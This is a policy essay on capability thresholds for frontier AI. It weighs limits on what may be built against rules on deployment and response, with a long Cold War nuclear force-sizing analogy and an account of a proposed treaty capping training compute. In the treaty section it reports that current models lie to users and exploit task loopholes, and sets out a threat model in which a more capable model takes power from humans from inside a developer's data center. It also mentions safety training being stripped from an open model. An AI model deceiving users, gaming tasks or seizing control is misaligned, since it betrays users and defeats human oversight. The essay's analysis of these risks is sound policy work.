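# Capability Thresholds on AI Development, Kept Separate from Rules on Deployment and Response

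## What a threshold can govern: building, use and response

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a prescribed action when an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches it. The ability might be breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work. The action might be a report to a regulator, a delay before release or a halt to training. Such thresholds apply mostly to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They are a recent idea. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published policies built on them in 2023. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without countermeasures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared this promise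 with the practice of older industries.

Company policies often use one threshold for several decisions, such as whether engineers keep training a model and whether customers get access to it. An alternative is to limit what anyone may build, based on the capability that some purpose requires, and to govern release, use and emergencies by separate rules. American planners in the Cold War did something similar with nuclear weapons when they sized the force by one criterion, assured destruction, and planned its use by another. Whether this separation makes sense for AI depends first on what there is to govern, and when.

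### A model's life and the points where rules apply

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides a model's life into nineteen stages, from defining the problem to archiving the retired system, but six are enough here.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts text well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A rule on building can apply before a run starts, when nothing dangerous exists yet. It may require the developer to notify a regulator, assess the risk or wait. Companies can also delay a run voluntarily. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment work (the effort to make models behave as their developers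 intend), as the Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Further training follows, mostly reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model tasks and reward success. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. In the article's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, with losses (prediction errors) of about 0.904 and 0.902. But they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house index of general capability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on building that covered only pretraining would have missed this entire difference.

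Developers test a model to find out what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, calls these tests frontier capability assessments. Companies decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background to make and use a biological weapon, and then test for them. A rule on testing can set who tests, how much effort they put in and when. Timing matters a good deal for limits on building, and experts tend to favor later checks. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Checking thresholds before deployment averaged 1.46, checking during training 0.83 and checking before training 0.46.

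Deployment means putting a finished model to use, and it usually starts inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and may let the model read private code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90 percent of it.

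Laws cover internal use unevenly. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper found that a proposed US federal act tied enforcement only to external release. California and New York had passed laws that mention internal use but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that developers put into service for their own use, except those that serve only scientific research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies fill the gap by disclosing what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

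At release, the developer either hosts the model, so that customers send requests to the company's computers, or publishes the weights. A rule can set conditions for either, or forbid publication. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a host can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, repair safeguards and shut the service down. It can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. They also cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from an open model for under 200 dollars of computing.

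That choice largely determines what is possible at the last stage, withdrawal. A host can roll a model back to an earlier version or retire it. A developer whose weights have been published or stolen cannot in effect decommission the systems that other people build on them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about both leaks and open release. An order to withdraw a model can therefore fail even if the developer never meant to release it.

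### Three decisions

These stages involve three decisions. The first is what may be built, which covers both kinds of training. The second is how a finished model may be used, by whom and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures such as monitoring, refusals and protection of the weights that lower the risk from a model of a given capability. The third is what to do when a model crosses a threshold or causes an incident, including whom to tell, whether to cut off access and whether to stop work on the successor. A response policy records this third set of choices, ideally long before anyone needs it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation organisation METR, already lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements of company policies.

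Toh and Jain write the rules on building and use as two inequalities. Let C be a system's capability and X the breadth of access to it, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). The rule on building sets a ceiling, C ≤ C_max. The rule on use is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where A is the system's autonomy, D the seriousness of consequences in the field where it works, and S its demonstrated safety. B falls as C, A or D rises, grows with S, and reaches zero at C_max. The ceiling alone would leave every system below it open to everyone, while B alone might let carefully vetted people run systems that nobody should run. Toh and Jain's curves are illustrative and not based on measurements, and their scheme covers response only indirectly, through the control that restricted access preserves.

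Internal deployment fits poorly into the division between building and use. A company that has its newest model design experiments and write training code is using one model and building the next at the same time. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release because it shapes the pace and direction of what the public gets later. Taken further, this becomes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, in the extreme without human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a rule to address this. According to La Nación, the rule would impose a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from advancing to its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

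### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold needs a unit, and the unit determines how early anyone can check it.

A compute threshold counts the operations used in training, as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Developers can forecast this number before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the appendix on threshold types in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that compute works best as a first filter, because better data, new architectures and more efficient methods raise capability without more compute. For example, a LessWrong user pointed out in backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 mostly took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded,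 had required developers to notify the government only above that number.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This is a much more direct measure of the danger than a count of operations, but it leaves out how many people would want to misuse the system, whether they could get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

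A risk threshold covers all of this, because it limits the probability and size of harm directly. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In principle, an AI regulator could do the same, for instance by ruling that a model may not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points.

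The risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of failed components, but estimates for frontier AI tend to come from consulting experts, as the Forum acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much, then trace how particular abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on it. The threshold is only as reliable as the company's account of the paths to harm, and nobody can identify every path for a general-purpose technology.

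### Limits set by need and limits set by danger

Capability thresholds also differ in how their level is set. A need-based threshold is set at the capacity that suffices for a legitimate purpose, and a danger-based threshold at the capacity that would suffice for a harmful one.

Two invented rules about biology illustrate need-based and danger-based limits. In the need-based one, a health ministry concludes that the country needs a model able to propose a workable vaccine candidate against any known family of viruses within a week, and it forbids models with more virology ability than that. In the danger-based one, a security ministry runs trials in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Five percent succeed with a search engine, and the ministry forbids any model whose help raises that figure to 25 percent.

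The two limits may fall in different places. If a model good enough for vaccines takes novices past 25 percent, the health ministry allows what the security ministry bans. If vaccines need much less capability, the health ministry bans some models that the security ministry would allow. Developers base their own thresholds on danger, deriving them from scenarios of misuse or loss of control. Among current proposals, the closest to a need-based limit is Toh and Jain's lowest tier, which covers models for teaching. They argue that students do not require the most capable model available, so designers should limit a teaching model's capability from the start. But they set their overall ceiling, C_max, by danger, at the point beyond which humans could not keep effective control.

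### One threshold, three effects

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron under the 25 percent limit.

Midway through reinforcement learning, testers find that Heron's help takes novices to 20 percent, and the trend points to 30 by the end. A development gate forbids starting or continuing to build a model past a threshold until a condition is met. If the limit is a development gate, the company has to stop before Heron reaches the threshold, even though no customer has ever used it. The testers switch off Heron's refusals because the gate guards against what a thief or an insider could do with the weights. The condition for resuming might be better security. If there is no such condition, the limit is what Schuett and colleagues call a red line, which applies whatever the safeguards.

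If the same 25 percent threshold is a condition on release, the company can finish training Heron at 30 percent without breaking any rule. Its staff can start using Heron to work on the next model the same day. Before selling access, the company adds refusals and monitoring, and testers try to get around them. Sales can begin once novices do little better with the protected Heron than with a search engine. The company cannot publish the weights, because anyone could then remove the protections.

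Suppose Heron had scored 15 percent in testing and gone on sale, and six months later outside researchers reached 28 percent with better prompts and tools. If the threshold triggers a response, the company must tell the regulator, block biological questions and perhaps withdraw the model. By then the dangerous ability would have been on sale for months. If the company had published the weights, it could do very little after learning that Heron was over the threshold.

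The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that crossing a capability threshold should call for more safeguards (1.21). They agreed less strongly that it should help decide on deployment (0.79) or on rolling back or shutting down a system (0.71), and least strongly that it should help decide whether to pause development (0.50). They were also more divided on that last statement than on almost any other. Support for pausing development and deployment was higher (0.83) when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The experts answered in 2024, before a model led a quarter of any laboratory's research, and opinion may have changed since.

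### Four positions

The disagreement over where rules should apply comes down to four positions.

- Governments should set a limit on what anyone may build and keep it apart from the rules on release, use and response.
- Developers should work under one framework, in which the same capability thresholds decide which safeguards both further training and deployment require, as the Frontier Model Forum's members already do.
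- Policy should limit the speed of progress and leave its final level open, so that safety work can catch up; Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".
- Rules should leave building alone and govern release, access and response, in line with the assumption Kwon and Casper find in existing regulation that duties begin when a product reaches the market.

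Amodei's proposals for legislation, as La Nación summarises them, combine a speed limit with a power for regulators to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

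## How nuclear planners separated the size of a force from plans for its use

The Cold War precedent for keeping limits on building apart from rules on use came largely from Robert McNamara, who as secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968 had to decide how many missiles and bombers the United States should buy. He adopted a force-sizing criterion called assured destruction, a need-based threshold that fixed the capacity sufficient to deter a Soviet attack and treated anything beyond that as surplus. A military staff in Omaha, Nebraska, followed other priorities in writing the employment policy, which set out how the weapons would be used and against which targets.

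### Why the Pentagon wanted a ceiling

The armed services asked for far more missiles than McNamara thought useful. His 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minuteman missiles, the newest American intercontinental type, in hardened silos by 1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,300. He rejected minimum deterrence, a force that could destroy Soviet cities in retaliation but could not fight Soviet forces. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, which he thought infeasible, costly and likely to provoke an arms race. He wanted to be able to hit Soviet bases and missile sites after a Soviet attack while holding a protected reserve that could still destroy the cities.

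This middle course set no obvious limit on the number of missiles. In June 1962 McNamara said in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that in a nuclear war American forces should aim at the enemy's military and not at civilians. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, then asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, recalled that McNamara kept asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" As Michael Krepon explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), if the United States built more missiles to destroy Soviet weapons, the Soviet Union could build more weapons, and each would be a new target.

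McNamara needed a standard for how large a nuclear force was enough, one that would not rise as the target list grew. According to Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Assured Destruction*, he moved abruptly during 1963 from avoiding cities to threatening their certain destruction.

### From missiles bought to damage done

The criterion required that enough American forces survive a surprise Soviet attack to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet Union's people and destroy half of its industry.

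Analysts started with the weapons on alert and subtracted those that a Soviet first strike would destroy, then those that would fail mechanically, then those that Soviet defenses would stop. McNamara ran this calculation in a 1961 memorandum, using optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. Of the 4,180 alert weapons he planned for 1967, about 1,500 would reach their targets in the median case and 638 in the pessimistic case. The force therefore had to be several times larger than the number of weapons needed for retaliation.

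The second part required an estimate of the damage arriving weapons would do. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, published such estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, one hundred one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The second hundred added 6 points of population and 13 of industry, and beyond that the added damage fell off sharply.

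The returns on additional warheads fell because Soviet industry was concentrated in large cities. McNamara's memorandum estimated that the 170 largest held about 80 percent of the country's industrial floor space. Once warheads had destroyed these cities, further ones would hit smaller and smaller towns. The problem was greater in China, where 84 percent of the population was rural. A 1964 review found that the return on each additional weapon dropped rapidly after the 30 largest Chinese cities.

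By these estimates, 200 delivered megatons would satisfy the criterion. McNamara's staff added a wide margin by planning for each leg of the nuclear "triad" (bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles) to be able to deliver 400 megatons. If all three legs worked, the total would be six times the 200 required. This was still a finite amount, and a planner could say when the country had reached it.

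The ceiling on the size of the force depended mostly on the purpose McNamara chose for it. The curve flattened only because he measured damage to cities. His 1961 memorandum compared his own force with the larger one that the military services wanted, which would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. In the median case for 1967, both forces would have destroyed 79 percent of urban industrial floor space. His force would have destroyed 7 percent of Soviet missiles in hardened silos, and the services' force 25 percent. McNamara wrote that the larger force would yield "very little in terms of target destruction", which was true of cities but much less true of silos.

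### Where the figure of 1,000 came from

The assured destruction criterion did not by itself determine how many missiles to build. In August 1963 the Pentagon used it to defend a proposal for 1,200 Minuteman missiles. An official who reviewed the proposal wrote a skeptical comment, now in the State Department's published records. It reproduces the Pentagon's estimates of the share of the Soviet population and industry that American retaliation would destroy in 1969, with submarines, bombers and other missiles held constant.

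| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 82% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 88% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 90% | 33% | 55% |

In the expected case, the United States could have met the criterion of destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, 950 missiles fell just short on industry and 1,200 just met the criterion. The number of missiles needed therefore depended almost entirely on how much bad luck the planners assumed. According to Krepon, McNamara had at first set a higher criterion of 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, which no force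 in the table meets in the pessimistic case.

The reviewer saw this weakness and asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" The pessimistic case combined six unfavorable assumptions, among them better Soviet defenses and less reliable American missiles. Even if each assumption had an even chance of being true, the chance of all six being true was less than 2 percent. Going from 950 to 1,200 missiles to insure against that case would cost about a billion dollars over five years.

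The reviewer also compared the Pentagon's arguments over three years. In 1961 the Pentagon justified the planned force by the need to strike Soviet weapons, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The planned total of land- and submarine-based missiles changed little, from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972. The reviewer suspected that McNamara had simply judged these to be the lowest numbers the services would accept.

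Later testimony supports the suspicion. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman because Congress would find the number acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have shown it was strategically necessary. Air Force proposals ranged from 2,400 to 10,000. Kaufmann called the assured destruction criterion "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" and "a white lie". The 1961 memorandum had already proposed 1,000 Minuteman for 1967, 900 fixed and 100 mobile, two years before assured destruction became the official argument.

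The criterion did help McNamara limit the number of missiles, because a standard defined by damage gave Washington a reason not to match the Soviet Union missile for missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005) describes how the Pentagon cut planned Minuteman production from 2,000 to 1,600 and then to 1,000, and capped all its intercontinental missiles at 1,054. The cap stayed in place even though the Soviet Union had 1,440 by 1970.

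But the cap applied to missiles, not warheads. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for 1968 to 1972, McNamara kept the 1,000 Minuteman missiles and proposed to give 400 of them multiple warheads that could each strike a separate target. He also asked for 31 submarines with a new multiple-warhead missile, Poseidon. He based these requests on the criterion itself. If the Soviet Union built a large missile defense, fewer warheads would get through, so the United States would need to launch more to do the same damage. A fixed standard of destruction could thus require more capability even if the number of missiles stayed the same. Missiles can be counted and take years to build, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them.

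### The war plan stayed the same

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, assigned the country's nuclear weapons to targets. Before McNamara arrived, its planners had separated it from the question of how large the force should be. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force colonel, helped to devise the plan in 1960, when the Navy and Army were attacking the Air Force's estimates of how many bombers would get through and how much they would destroy. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls that his way around the dispute was for the planners to claim only that they had made the best use of the available forces, and to treat the adequacy of those forces as an important but separate question. At a meeting in Omaha that December, the commander of Strategic Air Command pointed out that nobody still objected to which weapon went to which target, and the secretary of defense approved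 the plan. Kent's aim was to win a quarrel between services, but he drew a clear distinction, since planners can allocate whatever forces they have without knowing whether there are too many.

SIOP-63, which took effect in 1962, reflected McNamara's early wish to spare cities. Two of its five options were preemptive, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent, and three were retaliatory. Only the last retaliatory option added cities and industry to the nuclear forces and other military targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 18 percent of the weapons were aimed at cities and industry. McNamara switched to assured destruction the next year but did not change the plan, and the magazine concludes that assured destruction "never went into actual effect".

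A declassified review supports much of this account. In June 1964, well after the switch, the Joint Staff (the officers who serve the military chiefs) reviewed the guidance for the plan. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified records, the review reaffirmed all five options and kept Soviet nuclear forces as the first priority. Planners sought a 95 percent probability of severe damage to the most important of these targets, which could mean using several warheads on each. They deliberately kept cities in a separate option. The Joint Staff warned that if every attack hit cities, the United States would be unable to attack selectively and could invite the automatic destruction of its own cities.

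The size of the plan also had little to do with the criterion for assured destruction. By 1969 the smallest option sent about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces alone. Enthoven and Smith estimated that only 200 one-megaton warheads were needed to meet the criterion.

Even so, the two policies were connected. The National Security Archive sees McNamara's influence in the review's numerical targets for destroying China as a "viable" nation: 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and 50 percent of industrial floor space. The review also set aside a survivable force for striking cities, apparently the Polaris submarines. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, later insisted that "we never targeted cities". That claim is hard to reconcile with an option to strike urban and industrial targets, or with the Joint Staff's suggestion that population loss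 might be the main measure of success.

The size of the force and the plans for its use also affected each other. As American intelligence found more Soviet nuclear installations, planners added them to the target list, and the longer list raised the number of warheads the Pentagon said it needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that assured destruction weakened the case for more accurate missiles, which left later planners with fewer good options against Soviet silos. McNamara accepted the mismatch partly because he did not expect to follow the plan and was confident that he and the president could improvise in a war.

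### Arguments over the criterion

Before McNamara set a fixed level of damage as sufficient for deterrence, critics had already attacked the idea. In 1959 the Navy proposed a deterrent sized to destroy between 100 and 200 Soviet cities, and thought 45 Polaris submarines would be almost enough. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a study for the RAND Corporation, replied that deterrence depends on how the enemy compares risks. A Soviet leader facing defeat in a regional war, or expecting an American first strike, might accept losses that would be unthinkable in calmer times. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. They therefore considered a threat of ten million dead too low and 150 million more than enough, but wrote that "no exact line can be drawn" between them.

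McNamara's percentages fell inside that range, and nobody derived them from evidence about Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith described them as a judgment by the secretary that the president and Congress accepted. The best argument for them is that, if nobody knows how much damage deters, it makes some sense to stop where the curve flattens and more damage becomes very expensive. But on the flat part of the curve, a slightly higher requirement takes many more weapons. In the reviewer's table, the pessimistic case needed 200 more missiles to raise deaths from 30 to 33 percent. A small change in an arbitrary percentage could therefore have moved the ceiling a long way.

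Payne's *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016) argued against minimum deterrence, whose advocates by then proposed anything from several weapons to several hundred. One assessment by Air Force personnel arrived at 311. McNamara's force was much larger, but Payne's main objections apply to any standard that judges a force by the damage it can do to a society. He argued that the force needed to deter depends on the opponent, the moment and the circumstances, and that no one can know it in advance. Soviet leaders may have valued their army and their political control more than their cities. If deterrence failed, a president whose forces could only strike cities could not respond without inviting the loss of American cities, and allies might doubt that Washington would take that risk for them.

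The first two points are strong objections to the claim that McNamara had found the right number, but weaker objections to the practice of setting one. Payne prefers forces that are "flexible, diverse, and overlapping", and concedes that this approach also involves speculation. It sets no number at which to stop, so Payne has no answer to the question McNamara kept asking Kaufmann.

The point about a president's choices applies to forces built only for hitting cities. The Pentagon sized the American force by one standard and planned its use by another, so a president in 1964 had five options, four of which left cities off the target list. Payne also objects that threatening cities is immoral. The separation helped less with this objection because, although Payne is right that the choice of targets changes the death toll, it did not change it very much with the weapons of that time. In the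 1960s the Defense Department estimated that a strike on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million Soviet citizens. Another estimate, for a strike on both military and urban targets, was 70 million.

McKenna and Land (2024) argue in *Don't Get Lost in the Numbers* that debating the size of a force before settling its purpose "puts the cart before the horse". Both work on plans and policy at US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command. They would have officials first decide which risks nuclear weapons can address, what the weapons should deter and how to reassure allies. Officials would then consider the president's guidance on using the weapons and the practical demands of keeping them ready, and only after that debate numbers. They note that official American policy now works in roughly this way, with the strategy for using nuclear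 weapons informing decisions about the size of the force.

Their argument is strongest about aims. Nobody can say how large a force is enough without saying what it is for, and McNamara's criterion did rest on an aim, the deterrence of a deliberate Soviet attack. It is less clear whether detailed guidance on use must also come first. In 1962 the Air Force based its requirement on a plan for use and requested 10,000 missiles. McNamara got a lower number by leaving that plan out of the calculation. As a result, the force's official rationale did not match what its commanders intended to do with it, and presidents from Nixon onward spent years trying to bring the two closer.

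### A limit set by danger

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement set up by seven industrial democracies in 1987, now has 35 members that limit their missile exports. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting these to anyone. Five hundred kilograms is roughly the weight of a simple, early nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres is about the distance that matters in a compact regional war. The threshold is danger-based, marking the point at which a missile could be used in a nuclear attack, whatever the buyer wants it for. It also covers rockets for launching satellites, because they use the same technology.

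The line also applies to what a rocket could do, not just what its maker advertises. An exporter must consider whether a buyer could make the rocket fly farther with a lighter payload, or carry a heavier payload over a shorter range.

The regime restricts transfers but not building. Its members include the United States and Russia, which can keep their missiles that far exceed the line. Assured destruction, by contrast, was a standard for when the United States should stop buying weapons for itself, and it placed no restriction on other countries. A government can also apply a danger-based threshold to what it builds. In 2001, South Korea agreed with the United States to limit its own ballistic missiles to a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. The two governments relaxed the limits in stages as North Korea's missiles improved, and abolished them in 2021.

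## The case for a separate limit on what may be built

People who want a limit on building AI doubt that rules on use are enough for the most capable models. A government can own more missiles than it ever means to use and rely on rules about launching them, because a missile does nothing until someone launches it. Supporters of a limit doubt that the same approach would work for these models. They also doubt that companies will stop at a limit that loosens whenever their safeguards improve.

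### Why act before training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

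Developers train a model rather than write its behavior by hand, and people can interpret only fragments of the resulting weights. So nobody can directly give a model a particular goal or be certain how it would act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to stop them. A model with the same faults and far more ability could permanently take power from humans, whatever its owner built it for. Deployment rules for customers would not help if the takeover began inside the company's own data center. And once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

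The misbehavior is well documented, but extinction is a forecast that experts disagree about. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance unacceptable and note that nuclear regulators impose strict measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

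Advocates also distrust limits that depend on safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think Amodei's plan to let regulators block models that lack matching safeguards would fail, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warned that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. A developer can always point to a new monitor or a better training method, and its evidence that these work will come from a weaker model than the one it wants to build next. A fixed limit would avoid arguments over whether safeguards are good enough. But regulators who cannot tell how dangerous a model will be also cannot tell exactly where to set the limit, so advocates tend to favor a low one.

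The last part of the case is that a limit should be set early. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and has been preparing to sell shares based on a $30 trillion market. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) compares the situation to that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A company that has already paid for a training run has much more to lose from a ban than one that has yet to plan it. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes enforcement harder, because more chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

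### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would set such a limit. Its parties would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. The draft includes the second promise because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The United States and China would form an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run inspections and revise the limits. Other countries would join over time.

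The authors would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they settled for training compute as a stand-in.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
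| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The treaty deliberately sets a low ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep running all of these models, so the treaty limits what companies build next and leaves most current use unrestricted.

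Enforcement would rely on tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would look for undeclared chips through sales records, power consumption, interviews with data center technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

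New chips should be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would check what the declared chips are doing by using cameras and power readings and by rerunning declared jobs. They could also install slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run.

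The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of such progress, they could reach the same capability with about 3.7 × 10²² operations, which would take 27 days, without inspection. The ban would therefore cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of where they work.

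A country that found an illegal training run on its territory would have to stop it and report it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval. Individuals who did banned research would face penalties under national law. If a government itself cheated, other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means, including disabling its chips, which would be easier once the chips were in a few known places. Members would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside.

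Scher and colleagues draw on many precedents, such as the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They acknowledge that precedents show such rules are politically possible, not that they work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would have to do better, because by Scher and colleagues' reasoning a single failure could be fatal.

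The proposal is also out of date in one important respect. It could leave the running of existing models largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. If existing models can find better training methods, a treaty would also have to restrict how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive controls. It would then be hard to keep a limit on building separate from rules on use.

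### From Sacramento to Congress

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It set no limit on how capable a model could be, provided the developer met these conditions.

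Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. The first objection has held up fairly well, because many of Anthropic's leading models of 2026 would have fallen below the bill's compute threshold, which the state could not have changed until 2027.

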